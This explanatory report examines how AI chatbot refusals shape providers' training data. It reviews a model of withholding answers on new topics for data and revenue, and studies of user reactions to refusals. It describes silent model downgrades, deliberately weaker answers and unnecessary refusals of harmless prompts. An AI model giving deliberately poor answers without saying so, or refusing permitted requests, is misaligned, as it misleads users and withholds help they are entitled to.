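# Selective Refusal by AI Systems and Its Effect on the Data Providers Learn From

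## How declining a query changes what a provider can learn

Selective refusal means that an AI system answers some questions and declines others. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude all decline most requests for help with violent crime and some requests for medical or legal advice. The provider, the company that runs the system, decides which requests the system declines.

Refusals affect the training of later models as well as the people whose questions are declined. Providers train new versions of their models partly on interaction data, which records how people use the current version and includes prompts, replies, follow-up messages, ratings and corrections. Declining a question produces a different record from answering it, and the person who asked may behave differently afterwards. For example, a chatbot that declines most questions about drug doses collects few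 conversations about them. Its next version then has less to learn from on that subject, which gives the provider a reason to keep declining those questions. Engineers call this a feedback loop, a cycle in which a system's responses shape the data that shape its later responses.

### Ways of not answering

A refusal, in the broad sense, is any reply that declines to answer, whatever the reason. The most familiar kind is the safety refusal. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models. In 77% of cases the model replied without complying, and in another 2% a filter blocked the request before any model replied. The models failed to comply with 95% of prompts about violent crimes but only 47% of those seeking specialised advice. Li and colleagues chose the prompts for their harmfulness, so these figures don't measure how often an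 ordinary user meets a refusal. The relevant result for training data is the variation between subjects.

In an abstention, the system declines because it is unsure of the answer. For example, it might reply that it has no reliable information about a software library released last week. Only 1% of the refusals that Li and colleagues collected cited any lack of ability, which is about what one would expect, since the prompts asked for harmful things.

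A deliberately weaker answer is easier to miss than a refusal, because the user still gets something. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to choose between a direct answer, a refusal that suggests alternatives, and a "safe-completion", which gives general guidance but leaves out operational detail. In the later stage of training, the reward for each reply was the product of two scores between 0 and 1, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Plainly unsafe replies therefore received no reward, and curt refusals received little because they were unhelpful. When given a technically worded question about igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance, OpenAI's earlier model o3 worked out the electrical figures, while GPT-5 withheld them and offered to draft a checklist of what to ask the supplier. In practice,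 weaker answers overlap with outright refusals, since 39% of the refusals in Li and colleagues' data also supplied some safer substitute.

A provider can also pass the question to a weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, a narrow set of higher-risk requests either goes to a less capable model or gets no answer. *Classifier Fallback & Billing* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) describes automatic checks on every request to the more powerful Fable 5, which block offensive hacking techniques, laboratory methods in biology, and attempts to extract the model's summarised thinking. Anthropic tells users when these switches happen, but it has not always done so. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Fable 5 was silently downgrading some requests about advanced AI development, and that Anthropic made the safeguard visible after researchers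 complained. Without such a notice, a user cannot tell whether a poor answer results from a safeguard or from the limits of the model's knowledge.

Sometimes no AI answer appears at all. In January 2026, after *The Guardian* found misleading health information in Google's AI Overviews (the AI-written summaries above its search results), Google removed them for some searches about liver tests. Gizmodo (2026) found short excerpts from ordinary results in their place. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Show Less Often For Breaking News* (2026) reported that the firm Newzdash found Overviews for about 60% of health queries and about 5% of queries on breaking news. Coverage can therefore vary widely by subject, but we can't tell from these percentages why a summary was missing in any given case.

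Providers usually avoid answering a query because of safety, law or uncertainty. Not answering still affects the data they can later learn from, even if no one considered that effect. *Selective Response Strategies for GenAI* (Taitler and Ben-Porat, 2025) accordingly counts withholding an answer, giving a poorer one and claiming insufficient data all as "not responding". In the paper's model, however, the provider does consider future data when choosing what share of queries to answer.

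### What stays in the record

If someone asks whether two medicines are safe to take together and the system declines to answer, the provider still has the prompt. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) lists prompts among the data the company collects, along with the features people use, the actions they take and when they submit feedback about a reply. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) has a similar list, which also includes interaction logs and the model's thinking steps. So the provider also records the text of the refusal and whatever the user does next within the service, such as rewording the question, complaining or pressing the thumbs-down button.

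Prompts are useful to a provider even without good answers. Yuan and colleagues tested their models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT traffic, generating four new replies to each. A provider can also pay people to judge or improve the system's replies. Google, for example, employs reviewers who assess whether Gemini's replies were low in quality, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones.

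But a reviewer cannot reconstruct what would have happened had the user received an answer and acted on it. A programmer with broken code comes back and pastes in the error message. A patient might return to report that the pharmacist disagreed. These follow-ups carry information that the provider did not have when it produced the answer, and after a refusal nobody writes them. (The result is a case of selective labels, data that reveal the outcome only for the cases a decision-maker accepted.)

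Refusals also limit what a provider can learn from ratings. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the standard method for training a model on people's judgements. Developers start with a model that can already follow questions, collect people's preferences between responses, train a second model to predict those preferences, and then adjust the first so that its responses score well. The method relies on comparisons between whole responses, so if every response is a refusal, people can only indicate which refusal they prefer.

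A weaker answer gives the provider a fuller record than a refusal does, but the record is skewed. When Fable 5 blocks a request and Opus takes over, Anthropic keeps the rest of the conversation on Opus unless the user switches back. Any correction the user then makes is to Opus's answer, so Anthropic may learn little from it about what Fable 5 would have got wrong.

### Which chats the companies may train on

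A provider may store a conversation without being allowed to train on it. Terms for consumer accounts commonly allow training unless the user objects. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of six chatbots as they stood on 6 November 2025. Five allowed training on both user inputs and chatbot replies, and the only control they gave users was an opt-out. Google's terms differed only because its training clause is in its privacy documents.

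The current pages of the three largest Western providers fit that description. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* confirms that sharing is on by default for Free, Plus and Pro accounts. Google uses Gemini chats to train generative models while a setting called Keep activity is on. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* refers to chats that the user has chosen to allow, but the default has changed. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) reports that the company once trained only on the chats of users who had switched the setting on, and that in 2025 it began training on users' chats unless they switch it off. Anthropic gave existing customers until 8 October 2025 to decide, after which they had to make a selection to keep using Claude (Anthropic, 2025).

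All three companies exempt temporary or incognito chats from ordinary training. Business use is largely exempt too. *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that OpenAI excludes business accounts and its API by default, so a refusal there deprives the company of training data only if the customer has agreed to share it.

Giving feedback can make a conversation available for training even if the user has opted out. If such a user presses thumbs up or thumbs down in ChatGPT, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. Google collects the feedback together with up to the last 24 hours of chats, and Anthropic stores the whole related conversation for up to five years and may train on it. An opted-out user who marks down a refusal can therefore give the provider a conversation that would have stayed out of training if they had left without rating it.

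Providers treat chats differently when an automatic check or a person flags them as possible violations of the rules. Anthropic is the most explicit about this. It may use flagged chats to improve its internal trust and safety models even when the training setting is off (*How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*). When its systems flag a chat as a violation, it keeps the text for up to two years and the safety classifier scores for up to seven (*How long do you store my data?*). When the Keep activity setting is off, Google keeps chats for 72 hours and may still use them to protect against harm, with help from human reviewers. It keeps reviewed chats for up to three years and lists updating safety classifiers among its purposes.

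OpenAI permits authorised staff to read chats when they investigate abuse, and its privacy policy lets it keep content that it has banned for breaking its rules. In Trusted Access sessions, which support more sensitive work such as cybersecurity, OpenAI may also use what people write to improve its models, even if they have opted out, to strengthen its safeguards against cyber misuse.

A company may use less data than its own rules permit. Flagged chats are presumably more likely than most to contain a refusal, and the special rules for them mainly serve the detection of misuse. These chats can help a provider recognise requests it wants to decline, but they are much less useful for learning how to answer them. An abstention on an obscure programming question would not normally trigger a safety flag, so it falls under the ordinary rules.

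### Volume and composition

Refusals change both the amount of interaction data and its mix of subjects. Suppose a system receives 1,000 queries, 800 about coding and 200 about medicine, and refuses 5% of the coding queries and 60% of the medical ones. It answers 760 coding queries and 80 medical ones. The total is 840, or 16% fewer than it received, and medicine's share falls from 20% of the queries received to 9.5% of those answered. If the system had refused 16% of the queries in each subject, the total would have fallen by the same amount, but medicine's share would have stayed at 20%.

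Now let a quarter of the refused users stop asking. That removes 10 coding queries and 30 medical ones from the next round.

| | Coding | Medicine | Medicine's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries, first round | 800 | 200 | 20% |
| Answered, first round | 760 | 80 | 9.5% |
| Queries, second round | 790 | 170 | 17.7% |
| Answered, second round | about 750 | 68 | 8.3% |

In the first round the provider loses answers and reactions but keeps every prompt, so its logs still show how many people want medical help. From the second round it also starts to lose prompts. If the same rates held and no new users arrived, ten rounds of departures would cut medicine to about 2.3% of answered queries, without anyone at the company deciding to abandon the subject. Real users come and go for many other reasons, and a quarter is an arbitrary figure. The direction of the drift, however, depends only on refused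 users leaving more often than answered ones, and on one subject drawing more refusals than another.

A provider that noticed the imbalance could give each medical exchange more weight in training. In the first round, counting each of the 80 answered medical queries 2.375 times would bring medicine back to 20%. This would correct the balance between subjects but not within medicine, because the system did not pick its 120 medical refusals at random. If it answered questions about sore throats and declined those about overdoses, the extra weight would increase the next model's training on sore throats without adding any on overdoses.

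The example also leaves out where the 40 departing users go. Some may ask their question on a public forum such as Stack Overflow, where any provider able to collect the discussion can use it as training data. Others may ask nobody, or ask somewhere that leaves no public record, so the original provider loses their prompts and reactions and gains no public data in return. Whether refusing helps or harms later models depends largely on how much useful public data the first group creates and how much of its own data the provider loses by refusing.

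## The case for holding back answers on new topics

When a company releases a new programming library, thousands of developers have questions about it at once, and a chatbot trained before the release had almost no training data about it. If the chatbot answers anyway, many developers get a mediocre answer and make do with it. If it declines, more of them post on Stack Overflow. Other users ask what went wrong, propose fixes and vote on them, and the person who asked marks the fix that worked. The chatbot's provider can train its next system on the whole exchange.

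Taitler and Ben-Porat, who presented their work at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, base their case for selective response on this difference. They start from a feedback loop that harms the provider. A better chatbot draws people away from public sites. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) reports that researchers have documented falling participation on Stack Overflow and Wikipedia. The chatbot then lacks material on whatever comes next. Taitler and Ben-Porat propose that the provider withhold answers on a new topic for a while. The provider loses little by doing this early, because a chatbot with no knowledge of a topic has few users to lose there and little of value to offer them. The provider also needs the data most at that stage.

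The expected gain in data from holding back answers might undo itself. More data makes the chatbot better, a better chatbot attracts more users, and those users stop posting. A provider that held back at first could end up with less data than one that had answered everybody. Taitler and Ben-Porat built a mathematical model to find out when this happens.

### How the model works

In each of T rounds, the same population of users has questions about one new topic. The provider picks a response level xₜ, from 0 to 1, which is the share of users it answers among those who come to it.

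The provider starts with no data on the topic. Dₜ is the amount of data it holds at the start of round t, where one unit is what the forum produces in a round when every user posts there. The accuracy a(Dₜ) is a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the data. It stands in for everything users value in an answer.

Users weigh the provider against the forum. From the provider they expect a(Dₜ)·xₜ, which is the accuracy of an answer multiplied by the chance of getting one. From the forum they expect a fixed value s. The share of users who choose the provider is then

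σₜ = e^(β·a(Dₜ)·xₜ) / (e^(β·a(Dₜ)·xₜ) + e^(β·s)).

This is the softmax formula, a standard way to describe people who usually, but not always, pick the better option. β sets how sharply they respond to a difference in value. If β were 0, users would split evenly between the services regardless of value. At β = 10, a provider with a 0.1 advantage in value gets 73% of users.

Of the users who come, the provider answers the fraction xₜ, so the share of all users who get an answer from it is pₜ = xₜ·σₜ. Everyone else posts on the forum, and the provider collects what they write:

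Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ + (1 − pₜ).

The response level affects both how many users come to the provider and what share of them get answers, so partial silence reduces the number of users served more than proportionally. For example, with an accuracy of 0.7, a forum worth 0.5 and β = 10, a provider that answers everyone serves 88% of users. If it answers only half of those who come, its expected value drops to 0.35 and only 18% of users come, so it serves 9%.

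Two totals measure the outcome. The provider's revenue is the sum of γᵗ⁻¹·r(pₜ) over all rounds, where r turns a share of users into money and γ, a number up to 1, makes later money count for less. (The paper's general definition discounts by γᵗ and its worked example by γᵗ⁻¹, but the difference rescales every total equally.) User welfare is the sum of pₜ·a(Dₜ) + (1 − pₜ)·s, which includes the accuracy of the answer for each answered user and the value of the forum for everyone else.

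### A ten-round example

Taitler and Ben-Porat illustrate the model with ten rounds, an accuracy of a(D) = 1 − e^(−0.3D), β = 10, a forum worth 0.5, revenue r(p) = p² and γ = 0.9. The first unit of data lifts accuracy from 0 to 0.26, and later units add less and less. Squaring the share means that a provider with twice the users earns four times as much. They compare a provider that always answers with one that stays silent for four rounds and then answers everyone. Working through the formulas gives these paths:

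| Round | Data, always answering | Accuracy | Share answered | Data, silent for four rounds | Accuracy | Share answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.91 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 2.00 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.57 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 3.00 | 0.59 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.97 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 4.00 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| 6 | 3.26 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 4.12 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
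| 7 | 3.49 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 4.23 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| 8 | 3.67 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 4.33 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| 9 | 3.83 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 4.42 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 3.97 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 4.51 | 0.74 | 0.92 |

A provider that stays silent loses almost no revenue in the first two rounds, when a provider that always answers earns only 0.006 of its eventual 2.36. Silence loses much more by round 4, when the provider that always answers has 59% of the users. But the silent provider resumes answering in round 5 with an accuracy that the other reaches only in round 10. Its revenue over the ten rounds is 2.48, which is 5.4% more than it would earn by always answering.

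Welfare rises from 5.73 to 6.20, or 8.2%. (Taitler and Ben-Porat give about 7.6%, which matches the increase divided by the higher figure.) A small part of the gain comes from the first three rounds, when the chatbot is less useful than the forum but some users would choose it anyway, and withholding answers prevents that choice. Almost all the rest comes from better answers after round 4.

Four rounds is not the best length for either side. The same formulas give the following totals for other lengths of silence, each followed by answers to everyone:

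| Silent rounds | Revenue | Change | Welfare | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.36 | | 5.73 | |
| 1 | 2.36 | +0.2% | 5.73 | +0.1% |
| 2 | 2.41 | +2.1% | 5.78 | +0.8% |
| 3 | 2.54 | +7.9% | 5.95 | +3.8% |
| 4 | 2.48 | +5.4% | 6.20 | +8.2% |
| 5 | 2.16 | −8.4% | 6.34 | +10.7% |
| 6 | 1.71 | −27.5% | 6.30 | +10.0% |

Among these plans, the provider earns the most revenue with three silent rounds, while users as a group do best with five. In a fourth silent round, the provider would lose 0.38 and recover only 0.32 later. Users would lose only 0.07 in that round, because the forum is nearly as good as the chatbot, and would gain 0.32 later from better answers. So in this instance the provider holds back too little for users, rather than too much, as one might fear from a company that profits by withholding.

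### Why the extra data does not disappear

Theorem 4.1, the main result, shows that under one condition the gain does not undo itself. If the provider lowers the response level in a single round of any plan, it has strictly more data at the start of every later round, and a larger share of users in every later round in which it answers anyone.

The proof goes one round at a time. If the provider holds D units of data and serves a share Q(D) of the users, it starts the next round with D + 1 − Q(D). An extra unit of data adds one unit directly, but it also draws more users to the chatbot, which reduces new posts by the slope of Q. By the softmax formula, that slope is β·x²·a′(D)·σ(1 − σ), where a′(D) is the rate at which accuracy rises with data. Since σ(1 − σ) is at most 1/4, reached when users split evenly, and x² is at most 1, the slope is at most β·a′(D)/4. If accuracy never rises faster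 than 4/β, the slope is at most 1, so an extra unit of data reduces new posts by at most one unit. A provider that is ahead in one round is therefore still ahead in the next, and the same argument applies to every later round.

Where accuracy rises faster than this, a provider that starts with more data can end up with less. For example, suppose β is still 10 and the forum is still worth 0.5, but accuracy jumps from 0.3 to 0.9 as the data passes one unit. A provider with 0.95 units serves 12% of users and collects 0.88 units of new posts, which brings it to 1.83. A provider with 1.05 units serves 98% of users, collects 0.02, and ends at 1.07. The second provider falls behind because it became accurate enough to draw almost everyone away from the forum before the forum had produced much.

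The worked example satisfies the condition, since accuracy there never rises by more than 0.3 per unit of data and the limit is 0.4. But the limit falls as users become more sensitive to quality. At β = 40 it is 0.1 per unit, so accuracy would need at least ten full rounds of forum posts to rise from 0 to 1. That seems strict for topics a chatbot can learn from a few good threads.

Taitler and Ben-Porat describe the effect of holding back as "compounding". The word fits the silent rounds, each of which adds to the stock of data, but is misleading for the rounds that follow. Once the provider answers again, its larger share of users leads to fewer new posts than under the original plan, so its lead in data shrinks. In the example, the lead falls from 1.03 units at the start of round 5 to 0.54 at the start of round 10. The theorem guarantees only that the lead never reaches zero, not that it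 grows.

### Why the revenue curve matters

In each round, every user either gets an answer from the provider or posts on the forum, so the answered shares and the collected data add up to ten over ten rounds. Holding back leaves the provider with more data at the end (Theorem 4.1), so fewer users get answers from it in total. In the example, the sum of the answered shares falls from 5.91 to 5.41.

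If revenue were proportional to the number of users served, holding back would therefore always lose money under the theorem's condition. Discounting would make the loss worse, because the remaining answers come later. With r(p) = p in place of p², the four silent rounds would reduce revenue in the example by 15%. The provider gains only because squaring p gives extra weight to rounds with many users, so six rounds at around 90% of users bring in more revenue than ten rounds of slow growth.

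Taitler and Ben-Porat defend such curves on the grounds that a large user base can attract a disproportionate number of investors and partners. This is plausible for a young company trying to become the default choice. A company that charges each subscriber the same fee, or bills by the query, looks more like the proportional case, at least in the short run. On the other hand, the model leaves out the cost of answering. Each reply uses computing power, so a provider that loses money on some of its traffic has another reason to hold back.

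For given response levels, user welfare does not depend on the revenue curve. Refusing to answer may therefore benefit users even when it hurts the provider's business, and the provider then has no financial reason to refuse.

### Who gains and who loses

According to Observation 3.1 in the paper, compared with always answering, selective response can raise both revenue and welfare, raise welfare but lower revenue, or raise revenue but lower welfare. The worked example shows the first outcome with four silent rounds and the second with five.

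A smaller example shows how users can lose. It has two rounds, a forum worth only 0.2, β = 10, and a chatbot that is decent from the start but learns slowly, with an accuracy of 0.3 + 0.05D. A provider that always answers serves 73% of users in the first round and 76% in the second. If it stays silent in the first round, it serves none in that round and 82% in the next. Silence lowers welfare from 0.559 to 0.523 because it sends everyone to an inferior forum for a round in exchange for a small improvement in the chatbot. But if the provider earns money only when its share passes 80%, perhaps because a large partner signs up only with a market leader, then only silence earns anything, and a provider that cares about revenue will choose it.

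This case also helps explain the paper's most striking figures. Taitler and Ben-Porat define the price of always responding as the best achievable total divided by the total from always answering, calculated separately for revenue and welfare. They prove that the revenue ratio has no upper limit across instances. Their proof needs a revenue curve that stays close to zero and then rises sharply at some share of users, much like the 80% threshold. If always answering never reaches that share, it earns almost nothing, so the ratio can be arbitrarily large. A larger ratio requires a steeper curve, but the steepness only has to grow in proportion to the ratio's logarithm.

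For welfare, they prove that the ratio can come as close to 2 as one likes. This happens, for example, when users are almost indifferent to quality (β close to 0), the chatbot is nearly worthless however much data it has, and the forum is perfect. About half of the users then pick the chatbot in every round and get almost nothing, so permanent silence nearly doubles welfare. The gain comes from closing a bad service and doesn't depend on the forum's posts. The ratio therefore measures two benefits of silence, better data later and fewer bad choices now, and it can approach 2 through the second alone.

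These results show what can happen in some instances, but the paper does not estimate how common such instances are. The 5 to 10% gains in the worked example are probably a better guide to moderate cases, although those numbers are also invented.

### Finding the best plan

Taitler and Ben-Porat show that the best plan sometimes uses a response level strictly between 0 and 1. A provider therefore can't always find the best plan by comparing a handful of points at which to switch from silence to answering everyone, the pattern seen in the tables. In the instance they use as proof, the gain is only about 0.00001 and the accuracy curve is steeper than their own condition allows, but the conclusion does not depend on that instance.

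The reason is clearer in the two-round case from above with a different revenue curve. Suppose the provider earns 1 in any round in which it serves at least 50% of users, and 2 if it serves at least 77%. (The paper requires a continuous curve, so each jump stands for a very steep climb.) If the provider answers everyone in both rounds, it serves 73% and then 76% of users, and earns 1 each time. If it stays silent in the first round, it earns 0 and then 2. But if it answers about 82% of the users who come in the first round, it serves just over 50% of all users, still earns 1, and sends enough people to the forum to reach 77.7% in the second round, for a total of 3. When the provider answers everyone in the first round, the users it serves beyond 50% add no revenue, and each one means one fewer forum post to learn from.

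Because the levels in between matter, the provider has infinitely many possible plans and cannot test them one by one. The paper's algorithm is a dynamic programme. It works because the past affects the future only through D, the amount of data the provider now holds, so two histories that lead to the same D in the same round have the same best continuation.

The algorithm starts with the last round, where answering everyone is best because no later rounds can benefit from holding back. It then works backward one round at a time. For each possible amount of data, it tries every response level on a finite list and keeps the one with the highest total revenue. That total is the revenue from the current round plus the discounted best revenue from later rounds, given the amount of data that would result. When the algorithm reaches the first round, it has a complete plan. It rounds the amount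 of data to a grid with steps of size ε to keep the number of cases finite.

With T = 10, steps of 0.01 and eleven response levels from 0 to 1, the algorithm does about 110,000 small calculations (10 rounds × 1,000 amounts of data × 11 levels). Its running time grows as T²·|A|/ε, where |A| is the number of response levels. Rounding adds an error of up to ε in each round, and the property behind Theorem 4.1 prevents earlier errors from growing in later rounds, so the data is off by at most about ε·T. This error can affect revenue in each of the T rounds, so revenue falls short of the best possible by at most an amount proportional to ε·T². A second algorithm, which works only without discounting, maximises revenue while keeping welfare above a minimum that a regulator might set.

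The calculation is easy if the provider knows the accuracy curve, the users' sensitivity, the value of the forum and the number of rounds. For a topic that appeared last week, it knows none of these with any confidence. It could estimate them from earlier topics, but in the worked example, a mistake that keeps the provider silent for five rounds instead of three turns a gain of 7.9% into a loss of 8.4%.

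### An older argument for withholding

Economists had already studied how someone who knows more than the public can withhold information so that people try new things. Kremer, Mansour and Perry (2014), in *Implementing the "Wisdom of the Crowd"*, consider a planner who advises a line of people, each of whom picks one of two options and cares only about their own result. If the people are drivers choosing between two roads, and the familiar road's payoff lies between −1 and 5 and the new road's between −5 and 5, the first driver takes the familiar one. If everyone can see the result, the second driver tries the new road only when the first payoff was below 0, a one-in-six chance. Otherwise nobody ever tries it, even though it may be much better. If the planner instead hides the first result and recommends the new road whenever that result was at most 1, the familiar road was worth 0 on average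 in those cases. The second driver expects the same from the new road, so has no reason to refuse. A third driver who hears the same recommendation knows that it may rest on the second driver's good experience, so the planner can extend the experiment to first results up to about 3.23. The fourth driver tries the new road in the remaining cases. However long the line, only a bounded number of people bear the burden of experimenting. Kremer and colleagues point to the navigation app Waze, whose president admitted that it sometimes recommends a road because it has no information about it.

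*Exploration and Persuasion* (Slivkins, 2024) explains that the method depends on the planner knowing more than any one user and not revealing all of it. The method weakens when users have their own sources of information. *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information* (Chakarov, Cohen and Srebro, 2026) gives an example in which each person privately sees all earlier results with probability 1/2, and the planner cannot tell who has seen them. If the first option has turned out fairly well, no recommendation policy that everyone would willingly follow gets people to try the second. More flexible messages can succeed in that example, though not in every case.

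This resembles selective response only in part. Kremer and colleagues' planner wants to maximise welfare, and each driver who follows the advice does at least as well, on average, as by ignoring it. A provider that withholds answers for revenue doesn't guarantee this to its users. The driver on the untested road also reports to Waze automatically, through the phone's speed and location. A person whose question a chatbot declines has to go somewhere else, write the question out again and wait, and the provider has to be able to collect what follows.

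### The assumptions that carry the result

Ben-Porat (2025) labelled the work "Theory, TRL 1" and noted "many limitations" in *Strategic Content Creation*, the slides from a July 2025 talk. TRL 1 is the lowest level of the technology readiness scale and means that only basic principles are in place. Some of the work's simplifications are harmless, but others determine whether holding back answers is worthwhile at all.

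The model assumes that everyone who gets no answer from the provider posts on the forum. In practice, some people give up, and others read old threads without posting. Suppose that in the worked example only half of the users turned away during four rounds of silence post on the forum, while those who would have gone there anyway still do. The provider then returns in round 5 with 3.49 units of data instead of 4 and earns about 2.27, nearly 4% less than if it had always answered. Even with the squared revenue curve, the provider earns less by staying silent for four rounds than by always answering unless roughly 70% or more of the turned-away users post.

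Users in the model also know the response level before they choose, so during the silent rounds of the example fewer than 1% of them try the chatbot and the rest go straight to the forum. Real users usually find out by asking and being turned away, which wastes their time and may reduce their goodwill. The welfare formula leaves out both effects and gives a user who was turned away the full value of the forum, as if the reply there arrived at once.

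Taitler and Ben-Porat also model deliberately poor answers the same way as silence. A user who recognises a bad answer may well go to the forum, but one who believes it has no reason to, so the forum gets no post and the user leaves with wrong information. Their model leaves out both losses. The argument is therefore considerably stronger for an open refusal ("I don't have reliable information on this library yet") than for the inaccurate responses they also allow.

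In the equations, the forum's value stays constant however many people use it. *Braess's Paradox of Generative AI* (2024), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, models a forum that becomes more useful as people join and less useful as they leave. Users in that model can end up worse off than if the chatbot had never existed. If this effect were added, declining to answer would bring people back to the forum and make it better for everyone there. But if most of the experts had already left, the users the chatbot turned away would find fewer people able to help them, and the provider would collect less substantial discussions.

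The forum is also passive, and the provider gets its data free and in time for the next round. An actual forum could block automated collection, ask for payment or refuse large numbers of questions passed on by a chatbot. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) treats the forum as a party with its own aims. The provider proposes questions, and the forum decides which to publish. If the forum charges for its data, the charge reduces the gain from holding back, which in the worked example is at most 8% of revenue for the plans in the table.

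Taitler and Ben-Porat's analysis assumes only one provider. They acknowledge that competition would complicate it considerably, since a user who is refused an answer could turn to another chatbot instead of a forum, and a rival could train on the same public posts.

This analysis assumes that a system's accuracy on a new topic rises only with what people write on the forum. But a provider of programming help might also train on official documentation, or have its system run code and learn from the errors. *Good Question!* (2026) calls it an open question whether AI will always require fresh human-generated content. If other sources supply most of what a system needs, the provider gains less from holding back answers.

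Finally, D includes only posts by people the provider did not serve, although users' follow-ups to an answer also carry information about the new topic. Ben-Porat's slides mention this kind of data, with the example of a user fixing mistakes made by Base44, an app-building tool. The equations therefore attribute all of the provider's learning to silence and omit the information it loses by not answering.

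## The case for answering: refusals lose users and the data they would have produced

Someone who asks a chatbot why their code fails and gets a working fix will probably ask it something else tomorrow, but someone who gets a refusal may not. If they leave, the provider loses their later questions, corrections and ratings, including those on subjects its system handles well.

The argument for answering is that a provider that refuses freely loses users and their data, which makes its system worse and drives away more users. Hagiu (2024), in *Feedback loops and competitive advantage*, describes a cycle called data-enabled learning, in which more usage produces more data, more data improves the product, and a better product attracts more customers. Refusals interrupt this cycle at its start by reducing usage. Competition could make the damage much worse. *Competing Bandits* (2020), a theoretical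 study of rival firms that learn from their own customers, shows how a small loss of performance can grow until a firm is starved of users.

Strong evidence shows that people dislike refusals. It is harder to establish whether they leave as a result, and how much their data would have been worth.

### How people rate refusals

Chatbot Arena is a website where a person types a prompt, reads replies from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Pasch (2025) analysed 49,938 of these comparisons in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*. Ordinary answers won 36% of the time. Refusals on ethical or safety grounds won 8% of the time, and only 4% when the other model gave an ordinary answer. Refusals for technical reasons, such as having no access to live prices, won 16% of the time, and 13% when the other model gave an ordinary answer.

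After adjusting for the models involved and the length of the replies, Pasch found that a technical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 21 percentage points and an ethical refusal lowered it by 37. The difference matters for the proposal to hold back answers on new topics, because a provider that followed it would mostly be admitting ignorance, which is a technical refusal.

Voters also tolerated ethical refusals better when an automatic filter had flagged the prompt as harmful. These refusals won 11% of the time, compared with 7% when the prompt was not flagged. About 70% of ethical refusals were replies to unflagged prompts, which included jokes and questions about cheating in video games. So the low average win rate partly reflects refusals that may have been unnecessary.

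Most chatbot users see a single reply, unlike Arena voters, who also see another model's. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the single-reply situation in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*. They showed 599 US adults 18 questions each, with prewritten replies that appeared as if a chatbot were typing them. Some replies were true and others contained deliberate errors. Each group saw none, two or four refusals among the 18 replies (0, 11 or 22%). In some groups, the refusals included a brief reason, for example that the system had found conflicting information.

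Participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Refusals averaged between 1.2 and 1.9, depending on the group, while false answers averaged about 3.0 and true ones about 3.8. People were therefore much happier with a wrong answer than with a refusal, but they may not have realised that the answer was wrong. Their accuracy ratings work out at about 3.1 out of 5 for false answers and 3.9 for true ones, so a typical false answer probably seemed doubtful rather than plainly untrue.

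Giving a reason for refusing helped only when refusals were rare. With two refusals, giving a reason raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. With four, satisfaction rose from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be due to chance.

At the end of the experiment, Nahar and colleagues asked participants to rate the whole system on qualities such as trustworthiness and usefulness, and to say whether they intended to use it in future. The combined scores did not differ significantly between groups, even when the system had refused 22% of the questions, which counts against the case for answering. Only people with an unusually strong need for definite answers preferred the system that never refused. But the researchers had chosen the questions, so no participant went without an answer they needed. To find out whether refusals drive people away, we have to look at what users do when they ask their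 own questions.

### Do people stop after a refusal?

To measure whether refusals drive users away, a provider could answer and refuse the same kinds of request at random and count who comes back, but it would have to deliberately answer some requests it considers harmful. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, avoided this by using the fact that chatbots generate their replies partly at random, so the same prompt can be refused in one conversation and answered in another. For example, ten conversations with one version of GPT-4 began with an identical request for a story in which a character from the film *Encanto* hypnotises her cousin. The model refused nine times and complied once. The wording of the prompt cannot explain the difference, so anything the refused users did differently afterwards is more likely to be an effect of the refusal.

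Kireyev applied this idea to 354,127 conversations from two public collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, both gathered on free research sites. The conversations cover 15 models, four of which appear in two sets of conversations, making 19 combinations of model and conversation set. The outcome is whether the user sends another message after the model's first reply.

The analysis uses only conversations whose first message scored above 0.01 on OpenAI's automatic moderation scale. Kireyev describes these prompts as risky, but the threshold is low enough that 39% of WildChat's ordinary GPT-4o conversations exceed it.

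Exact duplicates are too rare to support the whole analysis, so the method also looks for prompts that are nearly the same. A language model converts each first message into a list of 1,024 numbers, and messages with similar meanings get similar lists. Kireyev uses these lists and the moderation score to estimate how likely the model was to refuse each prompt and how likely the user was to write again if the model answered. The second estimate is the comparison for each refused conversation. The method corrects errors in that estimate by checking it against answered conversations, giving the most weight to those most like the refused ones. As a check, Kireyev also paired near-identical prompts directly.

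Simply comparing refused users with answered users would exaggerate the effect of refusing, because people who send riskier prompts often stop after one reply, whether or not it is a refusal. For the open model Koala-13b, refused users were 21 percentage points less likely to write again than answered users. After Kireyev's adjustment, the gap was only 3 points, and the true effect could be zero.

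Thirteen of the 19 combinations had enough data for a reasonably precise estimate. In the table, "risky sample" means a set of WildChat conversations selected for prompts above the moderation threshold.

| Model | Conversations | Change in chance of another message (points) | 95% interval | Continuing users lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | WildChat, risky sample | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 | 51% |
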